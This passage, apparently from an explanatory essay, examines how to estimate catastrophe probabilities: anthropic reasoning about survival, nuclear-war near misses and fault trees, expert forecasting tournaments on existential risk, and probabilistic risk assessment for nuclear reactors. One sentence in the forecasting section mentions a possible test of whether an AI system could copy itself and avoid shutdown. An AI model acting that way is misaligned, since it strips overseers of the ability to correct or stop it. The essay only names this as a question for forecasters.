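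An example shows why multiplying the observed frequency by 5.5 would be a mistake. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either 50% or 10%, with both equally likely at the start. Humanity again has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. People look back over ten periods and find exactly one eruption. The table gives the expected results for a million possible histories at each rate.

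| | 50% chance of eruption | 10% chance of eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Possible histories | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Humanity survives all ten periods | 2,533 | 389,416 |
| Humanity survives with exactly one eruption on record | 977 | 38,742 |

At the higher rate, 39% of surviving histories contain exactly one eruption, compared with 10% at the lower rate. Comparing only these percentages makes the single eruption look like evidence for the higher rate, which is the mistake behind the shadow argument. But humanity is also about 154 times more likely to survive at the lower rate. Together, these facts favour the lower rate by 38,742 to 977, or about 40 to 1. If eruptions were harmless, the last row would contain 9,766 and 387,420 histories, and the odds would be the same.

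Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect. A doctor makes a similar mistake by concluding from a negative test that a patient is healthy without considering how likely the disease was beforehand.

Thomas finds the same problem in the corrections that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made. They took as given that humans had survived long enough to develop science, but that survival is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes this evidence, he recovers their original formula, even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop, so their original bounds need no correction. The same reasoning simplifies the case of vacuum decay. The 13.7 billion years without it put the average interval above 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence, compared with a bound of 2.5 billion years based on the date of Earth's formation.

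The observed frequency can still be lower than the true probability, as with any record in which the event has never occurred. Philip Trammell, an economist who commented on Thomas's paper, points out that this error has nothing to do with survival, because someone would make the same mistake about rain in a place where it had never rained.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers have proposed general rules for what people should infer from their own existence. Under the **self-sampling assumption**, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers in their world, including those not yet born. Under the **self-indication assumption**, they should also consider a world more likely in proportion to the number of observers it contains.

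The two rules disagree about how long humanity is likely to last. Suppose that either a billion or a trillion people will ever live, with equal probability, and you learn that you are about number 45 million. Under the self-sampling assumption, you were 1,000 times more likely to get that number if the total is a billion, so the odds are now 1,000 to 1 that humanity will end early. This is the **doomsday argument**. Under the self-indication assumption, you started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the larger total, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

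But the rules can agree about the past. In *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, Jessica Taylor (2023) imagined a cold war that would cause extinction with 99% probability in a high-risk world and 10% probability in a low-risk one. She gave the two worlds equal prior probability and assumed that a billion people live before the cold war and, if humanity survives, another billion after it. For someone born afterwards, both rules give odds of 90 to 1 that the risk was low. Neither rule supports the argument some people make that surviving the Cold War proves nothing because nobody would be here otherwise. Because the percentages are invented, the result does not estimate the real danger.

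Taylor's two rules agree because all the worlds that fit the evidence have the same population. Trammell considered worlds with different populations. In his example, the chance of extinction at the end of each year is either 50% or 10%, with equal prior probability. If the world can last at most two years, someone alive in the second year should assign a probability of 36% to the higher risk under either rule. If a third year is possible, the probability is still 36% under the self-indication assumption but rises to 40% under the self-sampling assumption, which gives more weight to worlds that end sooner, as in the doomsday argument. Both are well below the 50% that would apply if survival provided no evidence.

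### Replies to Thomas

The arithmetic of the eruption example is settled. If someone knows how many eruptions occurred and counts survival as evidence, the deadliness of eruptions gives them no reason to raise the estimate. Thomas's critics can still argue that survival should not count as evidence, or that people should compare themselves with a different group of observers.

Jonas Moss took the former position in comments on *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), in which Toby Crisford had made much the same argument as Thomas. Moss argued that people should treat survival as given, because they can only ever analyse worlds in which they are alive. He compared this to someone generating one history after another and showing you only the first with survivors. You would learn nothing from the survival in that history, and the anthropic shadow would return.

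Crisford answered with a version of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If survival is no evidence about which gun you have, you should not mind switching guns for a second round. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000 attempts. Moss withdrew the objection, accepting that it is incoherent to ignore the possibility of death when learning about a risk but include it when deciding what to do.

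A better reply is that the universe may contain a great many inhabited planets. Some would then have long histories even if the universe were very dangerous, and humanity might live on one of those. Thomas's example of survivorship bias shows why this could matter. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians learns little about their diet from finding that none had a fatal heart attack before 100. The researcher would learn much more if ten young people chosen at random all reached 100.

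Crisford found that the existence of many planets can restore the anthropic shadow, but only if people compare themselves solely with observers at the same point in their planets' histories. If the group also includes earlier observers, a high catastrophe rate makes a random member less likely to have a long history behind them, so humanity's long history is again evidence of a low rate. "The same point" is also hard to define across planets, since people could measure it from the planet's formation, the origin of life or the beginning of language. Trammell doubts that anyone endorses the rule that the shadow would require.

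Philosophers and scientists have not solved the reference class problem, which is how to choose the right comparison group. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the choice does not affect the important conclusions, provided the group is large enough for the question. This would count against the narrow group that Crisford describes, but their arguments are intuitive and they leave a formal theory for later. There is also a more basic, continuing dispute over whether the existence of life is evidence that needs explaining. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) rests on the view that it is, and acknowledges the standard reply that people should take the existence of life for granted from the start.

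Thomas also relies on a premise he expects to be controversial, that Jill should match her expectations to the known chance of an eruption even though eruptions affect how many people will ever live. He defended this view in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021), building on the philosopher David Lewis's principle that confidence in an outcome should normally equal its known chance. Someone who prefers the self-sampling assumption would apply Lewis's principle before knowing who they are, and would then become more confident that they live in a world with fewer people.

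The self-sampling assumption would bring back the doomsday argument, but it would not make high natural extinction rates plausible. If the population had always been steady and humanity could last indefinitely, the assumption would give the most support to a natural extinction rate of about 1 in 460,000 a year, and hundreds of thousands of times less support to a rate of 1 in 14,000.

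## Near misses and expert judgement

Humanity's long survival is no guide to the risk of nuclear war, and the 77 years without a nuclear exchange are a short record. To learn more from those years, analysts study **near misses**, incidents that went part of the way to a catastrophe and stopped. They then calculate

catastrophe rate = rate of dangerous incidents × chance that one becomes a catastrophe

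Dangerous incidents are more common than catastrophes, so people can often count them. The chance that an incident escalates is much harder to estimate, and for nuclear war the estimate usually comes from judgement.

### A coin that teeters

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman compares each year since 1955 to the toss of a coin that shows heads if a nuclear war breaks out. Every toss so far has come up tails. If the coin had dropped flat each time, that would suggest it was heavily weighted towards tails. But in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, it teetered on its edge before falling, and a simple count of tails leaves that out.

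Hellman's example from engineering is the Concorde, the supersonic airliner. It had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a tyre hit debris on the runway, burst and ruptured a fuel tank. The fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Concordes had been bursting tyres at 10 to 100 times the rate of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those bursts had punctured a fuel tank. Engineers could have used leaks on other aircraft to estimate the chances of a fire and a crash. Hellman thinks such an estimate might have led to the Concorde being grounded before anyone died.

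For nuclear war, the simplest calculation uses a rate of one Cuban-type crisis in 77 years. President Kennedy's lower figure for the odds of war during the crisis was one in three, which gives 1/77 × 1/3, or about 0.4% a year. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the risk at no more than one in a hundred, which gives at most about 0.01% a year. These two figures differ by a factor of 33, although both men sat in the same meetings. The frequency of such crises is also uncertain, since at 95% confidence, one crisis in 77 years is compatible with an average gap of 14 to 3,000 years.

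Other participants' views of the risk differed even more. *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020) quotes Douglas Dillon, another of Kennedy's advisers, as saying they "didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange". Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, remembered thinking he might not live out the week.

None of them knew all the facts. American destroyer crews forced Soviet submarines to the surface without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, a fact that became known only 40 years later. Most of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes on Cuba followed by an invasion, unaware that Soviet troops there had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel it. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a historian who knows all this could still defend either Kennedy's figure or Bundy's,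 depending on how close the submarine and other incidents came to disaster. Kennedy and Bundy may also have allowed for such dangers without knowing the details, so it is unclear whether the later discoveries should raise their figures.

In 2008 Hellman broke the path to war into smaller steps. He counted three events in 50 years that might have started a Cuban-type crisis, one of which did. He then guessed that such a crisis would have a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and gave the same range for the chance that first use would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives an annual probability of full-scale war between 0.02% and 0.5%. The historical record supports the early steps, but nearly all of the range comes from the two guesses.

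Hellman now prefers a rougher argument. He thinks 10% a year is too high to fit a record with no failures, and 0.1% is too low because current policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before they failed. That leaves about 1% a year, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%. The upper limit is sound, but the lower limit is much weaker because nothing in the record rules out a rate of 0.1%. Most of the roughly 1,000 people Hellman informally polled agreed with him, but this shows only that many people share his intuition.

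### War by false alarm

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) studied the narrower danger of inadvertent war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires its missiles in what it believes is retaliation. They set out the ways this could happen in a fault tree, the kind of diagram engineers use for reactors.

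In the American system, a warning from one set of sensors leads officers to hold a conference and investigate. If another set of sensors appears to confirm the warning, they call a more serious conference. If the threat still looks real, they call a third to brief the president, who may have only minutes to decide. Public records for 1977 to 1983 show between 43 and 255 conferences a year at the lowest level, but only six at the middle level in the whole period. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the Russian system works much the same way. They put the chance of a US–Russian crisis at between zero and 6% a year, with 2% the most likely value, and assumed that leaders would be more willing to believe an alarm during a crisis.

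They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain number from a range. The median estimate was 0.9% a year, and the middle 90% of the results ran from 0.02% to 7%. When they assumed that nobody would launch on a false alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3% and the middle 90% ran from 0.001% to 5%.

The inputs that contributed most to this spread were the time leaders would have to decide, the yearly number of middle-level alarms, whether the apparent attack came from submarines or from land, and the chance that leaders would launch. Nobody has data on the last of these, since no leader has ever launched on a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues therefore used a uniform prior, as Laplace did for sunrises. If leaders had faced two such briefings and never launched, this prior would give a 25% chance of a launch at the next one. The fault tree therefore still requires estimating the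 probability of an event that has never been observed, which is now the decision to launch rather than the war.

Cutting the number of false alarms in the model reduces the risk by less than one would expect. Fewer alarms would also mean fewer past cases in which officers decided not to take an alarm to the president, so the uniform prior gives a higher chance that they will take the next one to the president.

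Barrett and colleagues warn that the model probably overstates some of the individual probabilities but leaves out many ways in which a war could start. They trust ranges and comparisons more than any single figure. For example, if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median estimate would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. The estimated benefit also depends on the model, but a government could reasonably act on it without knowing whether the original risk was 0.1% or 1%.

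*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) tries to cover every route to nuclear war and lists 14 scenarios. In six, a state feels threatened and knowingly strikes first, after a conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis has escalated by design or by accident. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack, perhaps because of a computer fault, a military exercise or a terrorist bomb. The paper also compiles 60 historical incidents to go with these scenarios.

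Baum and colleagues gave no probabilities for nuclear war because they thought any figures would involve too much guesswork. Turning incidents into a rate requires judging how close each one came to war, and specialists disagree completely about this. Baum and colleagues cite one study that found many incidents came very close, and another that found none had since 1945.

### Fragility or working safeguards

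The most famous submarine incident shows how such a disagreement can last. By one account, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo, and war was avoided only because another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. By a second account, Arkhipov helped to calm the captain down, but the submarine was never close to firing. Hellman suggests the chance of a launch was around 25%, reasoning that one of the two officers wanted to use the weapon. Someone who believes the second account would put it near zero.

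Even people who agreed on what happened could draw opposite conclusions from it. One might say that the world survived because of one man's temperament, while another might say that the Soviet navy involved more than one officer in such decisions so that the outcome would not depend on one man, and that the arrangement worked.

Both readings have some force, because a near miss is evidence about both numbers in the formula. It shows that events can get as far as a captain reaching for a nuclear torpedo, which should raise the estimated rate of dangerous incidents, but also that a safeguard held, which should lower the estimated chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe. Someone who already knew how often such incidents happen would learn only about the safeguard and should feel slightly safer, while someone who already knew how well the safeguard works would learn only that incidents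 happen and should feel less safe. Most people know neither, so their conclusion depends on which number they were less sure of beforehand.

One success is very weak evidence that a safeguard is reliable. A safeguard that has worked in its only test could still have a failure rate of up to 95%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

A full count of how far each incident went would help to separate the two readings. Suppose that 1,000 false alarms reached the first check, 100 reached the second and 10 reached the last. Each early check would be stopping about nine alarms in ten, and an analyst might guess that the last one does about as well. If 10 alarms out of only 20 had reached the last check, the early checks would together have stopped only half, and preventing a catastrophe would depend almost entirely on the last. The count would have to include incidents that an early check stopped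 at once, which historians have little reason to record.

Analysts would also need to know whether the checks fail together. Baum and colleagues point out that high tension makes some kinds of false alarm more likely and leaders more likely to act on them. A safeguard that has worked a hundred times in calm years may therefore perform much worse in a crisis.

Governments keep much of this information secret. Barrett and colleagues had only seven years of public figures on American alarms. Hellman would like governments to declassify more war games so that researchers could see how often players end up in a nuclear war they did not intend. Games would provide repeated trials, but players who know nobody will die may behave differently from real leaders.

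### Precursor analysis in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers have a more systematic way to judge how close an incident came to disaster. They call an incident a precursor if it matches the early part of an accident that could melt the reactor core. They then use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the rest of the accident would have followed (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2021, *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*).

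The model lists the events that could start an accident and the equipment that could stop it, with a failure probability for each item. When something breaks, the engineers set its failure probability to one, leave the probabilities for the other equipment unchanged, and recalculate the risk to the core. If an event that could start an accident has already happened, they treat it as certain too.

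In one example from Ayoub and colleagues, a pump that supplies backup cooling water is out of service for a month. The outage raises the modelled frequency of core damage from 3.9 to 7.4 per 100,000 years of operation, which adds about three in a million to the probability of core damage over that month. In another example, a plant loses its outside power supply while one of its two emergency diesel generators is broken. The probability of core damage is then about 1 in 770, more than 400 times the probability added by the pump outage.

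This largely resolves the argument over fragility and safeguards, because the engineers know which safeguards were left and how often each kind fails. Pumps and generators are common, so operators have recorded many failures. Some of the numbers are still judgements, especially those for human error. Where Ayoub and colleagues had no better information, they used ranges whose upper limit was ten times the lower. The results also depend on how well the plant model describes the real plant.

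No such data exist for presidents and generals. Hellman acknowledges the difficulty. A cooling pump either works or fails, whereas crises vary in severity, and people often cannot tell which of two crises was more dangerous. An analyst estimating the chance that the next crisis becomes a nuclear war has to rely on expert judgement.

### Asking how a crisis would escalate

Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops with 36 participants, including nuclear policy experts, country specialists and forecasters with good records. They read about imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. In each crisis, 25 people had already been killed. Participants then estimated the chance of each further step of escalation, from 100 more deaths, through a nuclear alert, to a nuclear attack on an American state.

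For one of the Chinese scenarios, participants' estimates of the chance of an attack on America differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, one participant's figures implied an attack after about 11 seconds, while another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Participants who gave the very smallest estimates probably all meant "practically impossible", but the differences remained enormous after the organisers set aside the extremes. Estimates did not depend on field of expertise.

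Most participants stressed in discussion how hard it was to foresee the course of a crisis, yet their estimates were confident. Asked in effect how an all-out war would come about, a typical participant put 70% to 75% of the probability on a single sequence of steps out of 16. But participants disagreed about which sequence was most likely, and together they picked five to eight different ones for each scenario.

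Workshop participants agreed more about where to intervene. Their figures implied a 40% to 45% chance that an adversary who put nuclear forces on alert would do so before 100 people had died, suggesting that early alerts were a neglected target for prevention. As with Barrett's fault tree, comparing precautions may be more useful than estimating the overall probability.

Surveys that ask for the overall risk get less extreme answers. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5%, or about 0.25% a year. The median among 41 **superforecasters**, people who had outperformed others in earlier contests to predict world events, was 1%, or about 0.05% a year. Both figures lie between those that follow from Bundy's and Kennedy's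 odds, though this may be only because everyone had the same crisis in mind.

A median can also hide disagreement. In 2005 the office of US Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The median was 20%, but the answers ran from zero to 100%. Only 18 people gave answers in the most common range, 1% to 9%, so Scouras concludes that most of the experts must have been wrong. The absence of an attack in those ten years does not refute the median, which implied an 80% chance of no attack.

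### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of such judgements began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest mostly experts on particular dangers. Over four months they made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, first alone and then in teams, where they wrote out their reasons and revised their figures. The organisers paid for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

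Forecasters in 2022 could not be paid for being right about 2100, so for distant questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Hadshar reports, in an account of the AI results, that those who did this best also gave lower estimates of catastrophe. This might mean that better forecasters see less danger, or only that superforecasters know their colleagues, since their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who are a small group and often talk to one another.

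The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and extinction includes any fall in population to below 5,000.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
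| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% |

The gap hardly closed, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that their estimates reflected their general outlook as well as their knowledge of each subject.

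In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if the participants were patiently weighing evidence, as Bayes' theorem requires. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially when no outcome will soon show whether they were right. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

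Who joined the tournament and who dropped out may also have affected the results. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is particularly concerned with existential risk. Commenters on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may not represent their fields. Some participants blamed the format, since they had to argue through written comments and often waited a week for an answer.

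Wording can have a larger effect than any of this. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the question used odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less affected by wording, but nobody had tested this.

### How the forecasts have fared

By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

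Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across four questions about AI tests, including this one, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

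The two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably but did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow changes or unlikely events that did not happen. They would be useless for predicting a catastrophe without precedent, since they would always predict that it would not happen.

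The organisers had hoped that short-term results would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but they found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are only modest evidence in their favour, because someone can correctly predict how fast AI will improve and still misjudge whether it will kill people.

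### Why scoring cannot settle the dispute

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller and more intensive approach. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks trying to understand one another. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. By the end, the worried group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

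Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain their disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The two groups therefore had different priors, and little data that could outweigh either.

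The two groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI system that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the organisers calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap. The groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance of some severe harm from AI in that period at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about when the harm would happen and how bad it would be.

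More scored questions would help, but it would take a great many. Suppose that each of a long list of unlikely events has a true probability of 1%. One forecaster says 1% every time and another says 0.1%. An event that happens favours the 1% forecaster by 10 to 1. An event that does not happen favours the 0.1% forecaster, but only by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009 to 1. On average, each question adds

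0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the 1% forecaster. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes a little over 200 questions. Even then, there is a 12% chance that none of the events will have happened, and the record would favour the wrong forecaster by about 7 to 1.

Those 200 questions would also have to be independent and call for the same skill as the question about the catastrophe itself. The tournament's AI questions were not independent, because the same advances in AI raised the scores on several tests at once. The tournament did ask about smaller nuclear disasters. One question, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, was whether a nuclear weapon would be used and kill more than 1,000 people by 2024. No such attack occurred, but a single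 period without one is very weak evidence for a forecast of 0.1% over a forecast of 1%.

Waiting until 2100 would not settle the argument about AI either. If no existential catastrophe has happened by then, the outcome will favour the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% over the worried group's 20% by only 1.25 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the worried group's estimate by 167 to 1, but it might leave no survivors to compare the two.

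## Probabilities calculated from models of how a catastrophe would happen

Forecasters judge the probability of a catastrophe as a whole, or of a few large steps towards it. Engineers usually divide the catastrophe into much smaller steps, such as a pump failing or a generator not starting, which have happened often enough to be counted. They then calculate the probability of the catastrophe from the probabilities of the steps. This method, **probabilistic risk assessment**, has had its hardest test in nuclear power, where engineers calculated that serious accidents would be very rare and several then occurred.

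### Multiplying failures along a path

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reduces the method to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Engineers use two kinds of diagram to find what can go wrong. An **event tree** runs forward from a disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. A fault tree, like the one Barrett and colleagues drew for nuclear war, runs backward from a system's failure to its possible causes.

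Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power once in 20 years on average. Its backup generators then fail one time in 1,000, and when they do, the staff fail to restore power in time once in ten cases. The rate for this path is 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 5 in a million a year. A full assessment adds up the rates of thousands of such paths. The usual result is a core damage rate, the expected number of times a year that the fuel in one reactor suffers serious damage.

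Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, recounts an early example from 1966. General Electric argued that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure each year, because each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

This multiplication is correct only if the failure of one subsystem makes the others no more likely to fail. Suppose instead that one in every hundred of a subsystem's failures comes from a flood that disables all three together. Each subsystem still fails once in a hundred years, so its maintenance record looks the same as before. But a flood now disables all three once in 10,000 years, and the total is

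1/10,000 + (0.0099)³ ≈ 1/9,900

That is about a hundred times the original figure. If engineers made each subsystem ten times less prone to ordinary failures, the total would fall by only 1%, because nearly all the risk comes from the flood.

In 2011, a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance that exactly 12 would fail in the same year would have been about 1 in 100 billion.

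Engineers can also leave out a path, and each omission makes the total too low. The first comprehensive American reactor study, the Rasmussen report of 1975, gave only a cursory analysis of a fire that year at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and engineers built detailed fire models only later. Around 1990, French analysts found that a reactor's core damage rate during shutdown could, under some conditions, be comparable to its rate at full power. American regulators then commissioned similar studies of American plants.

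Estimates for individual parts have been more accurate. Siu and colleagues report that the component failure rates in these assessments generally agreed with later operating records, and that early estimates of how often accidents would begin were too high. If engineers have underestimated the total probability, the more likely reasons are that failures are linked and that the models leave out some paths to an accident.

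### Eight damaged cores

Raju compared the calculated rates with the observed rate. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). In that time, fuel had melted in eight reactors: two at Saint-Laurent (France), one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald (East Germany), and three at Fukushima. That is about one core-damage accident for every 1,900 reactor-years.

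Indian licensing guidelines call for new plants to have a calculated core damage rate below 1 in 100,000 a year. If that had been the true rate everywhere, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.15. When accidents are independent and the expected number is m, the chance of exactly k accidents is

e^(−m) mᵏ / k!

Adding this up for eight or more accidents gives about 6 in a trillion.

The three accidents at Fukushima were not independent, since one tsunami caused them all. Some analysts leave out smaller accidents, such as the one at Saint-Laurent in 1969, which melted 50 kilograms of fuel. The table shows how much the result depends on how accidents are counted.

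| Accidents counted | Chance of at least that many at 1 in 100,000 a year | Chance at 1 in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Eight damaged reactors | 1 in 160 billion | 1 in 5,300 |
| Six, with Fukushima as one | 1 in 65 million | 1 in 210 |
| Three: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 5 |

A rate of 1 in 100,000 looks too low to be right for the world's reactors, whichever accident count is used. A rate of 1 in 10,000, at the upper end of what engineers calculated for many older plants, is hard to reconcile with six or eight accidents but quite compatible with three.

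Raju also tested the manufacturers' figures for new reactors, which ranged from 1 to 7 in 10 million a year. The highest was the French company Areva's figure for its EPR design. Raju put the probability that the true rate was as low as Areva's figure at about 1 in 100 billion, even after allowing for steady improvement in safety and counting Fukushima as one accident. But this calculation assumes that safety had improved at most 50-fold since the first commercial reactors, and the EPR would have to be more than 700 times safer than the historical average to match Areva's figure. The assumption nearly rules out that figure before any accidents are counted. The accident record is strong evidence about the reactors it covers but much weaker evidence about a new design.

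Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 aircraft would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but this happened twice in the first 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

### How large the accidents were

A core damage rate doesn't measure how bad the damage is. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared the losses engineers had calculated in the Rasmussen report with the losses from 99 nuclear incidents and accidents. The calculated frequency fell quickly for losses above $1 billion. In the real data, events that cost ten times as much were only about a fifth as frequent, with no sign of an upper limit on losses. Events costing more than $1 billion happened about a hundred times as often as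 the calculations implied.

They offer a simple model of how small errors could produce such a large gap. An accident passes through a series of levels. At each level it has a fixed chance of going on to the next, where the additional damage is larger by a fixed factor. The calculated curve fits a 90% chance of going on and damage that grows by 5% a level, while the real losses fit a 95% chance and 10% growth. An accident is about 220 times more likely to last 100 levels at 95% than at 90%, and it also does more damage on the way. An engineer could easily be wrong by five percentage points about the chance that an accident will get worse.

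The model shows that small errors can have this effect, not that they did. Sornette and colleagues warn that their database, which a researcher assembled largely from archives and press reports, is too unreliable to support policy recommendations. It also mixes different kinds of nuclear facility, and the calculated curve dates from the 1970s. But some of the causes they suggest are easier to check. Assessments usually treated each reactor separately and assumed its surroundings were intact, but an earthquake or tsunami can strike several reactors at once and cut the roads and power lines that rescuers need.

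### The regulator's answer

After Fukushima, critics complained that accidents had happened much more often than probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) implied. Siu and colleagues reply that "PRAs do not make predictions". They compare an assessment to the odds for two fair dice, which show that seven is the most likely total but do not predict the next roll. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects an assessment to identify the next accident. But a long record that disagrees with an assessed rate is still evidence against that rate, just as a gambler who kept rolling double sixes would have reason to doubt that the dice were fair.

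Their objection to pooling reactors is more serious. Dividing the world's accidents by the world's reactor-years treats every plant as identical and unchanging. But calculated rates differ more than tenfold among plants in the United States alone, and operators have made many improvements after accidents and in response to the assessments. After Fukushima, analysts published estimates ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 a year, depending on which accidents they counted and which reactors they pooled. A pooled estimate is of little use to a regulator deciding whether a particular plant needs another generator.

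But differences between plants are not enough to defend the calculated rates. If accidents at different plants are independent, the expected number depends only on the average rate, not on how much plants vary around it. For a fleet with an average rate of 1 in 100,000, the expected number would still be about 0.15. The objection holds only if nobody had calculated such a low rate for the plants that had accidents, and an accident at a Soviet reactor is certainly not a fair test of an American assessment.

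A fairer test uses American plants alone. Their light-water reactors, the ordinary commercial type, had one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. Recent American assessments put the rate of core damage between 4 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a median of about 1 in 20,000. At the median rate, the chance of at least one accident over those reactor-years was about 17%, so the record is consistent with the models. It doesn't confirm them, because even at a rate 20 times higher, the chance of no more than one accident would have been about 10%.

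The regulator relies more on comparisons. Engineers judge a proposed change by calculating the core damage rate with and without it and taking the difference. Many errors affect both figures in the same way and largely cancel out. Assessments also identified dangers that engineers had neglected. The Rasmussen report concluded that a small pipe break could contribute more to the risk than the large break that designers had concentrated on, and it drew attention to human error and failures with a common cause. In 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it did not consider the report's figures for overall risk reliable, but engineers kept using the method to find weak points.

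### Very low estimates in Japan

The argument has returned in Japan, where regulators have required plants to publish assessments since the Fukushima accident. Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, compared 11 Japanese reactors with American ones of the same generation and general type. The average calculated core damage rate for the Japanese reactors was about 2.5 in a million a year, roughly a tenth of the American average. Some of these reactors, although decades old, had rates as low as those of new American designs.

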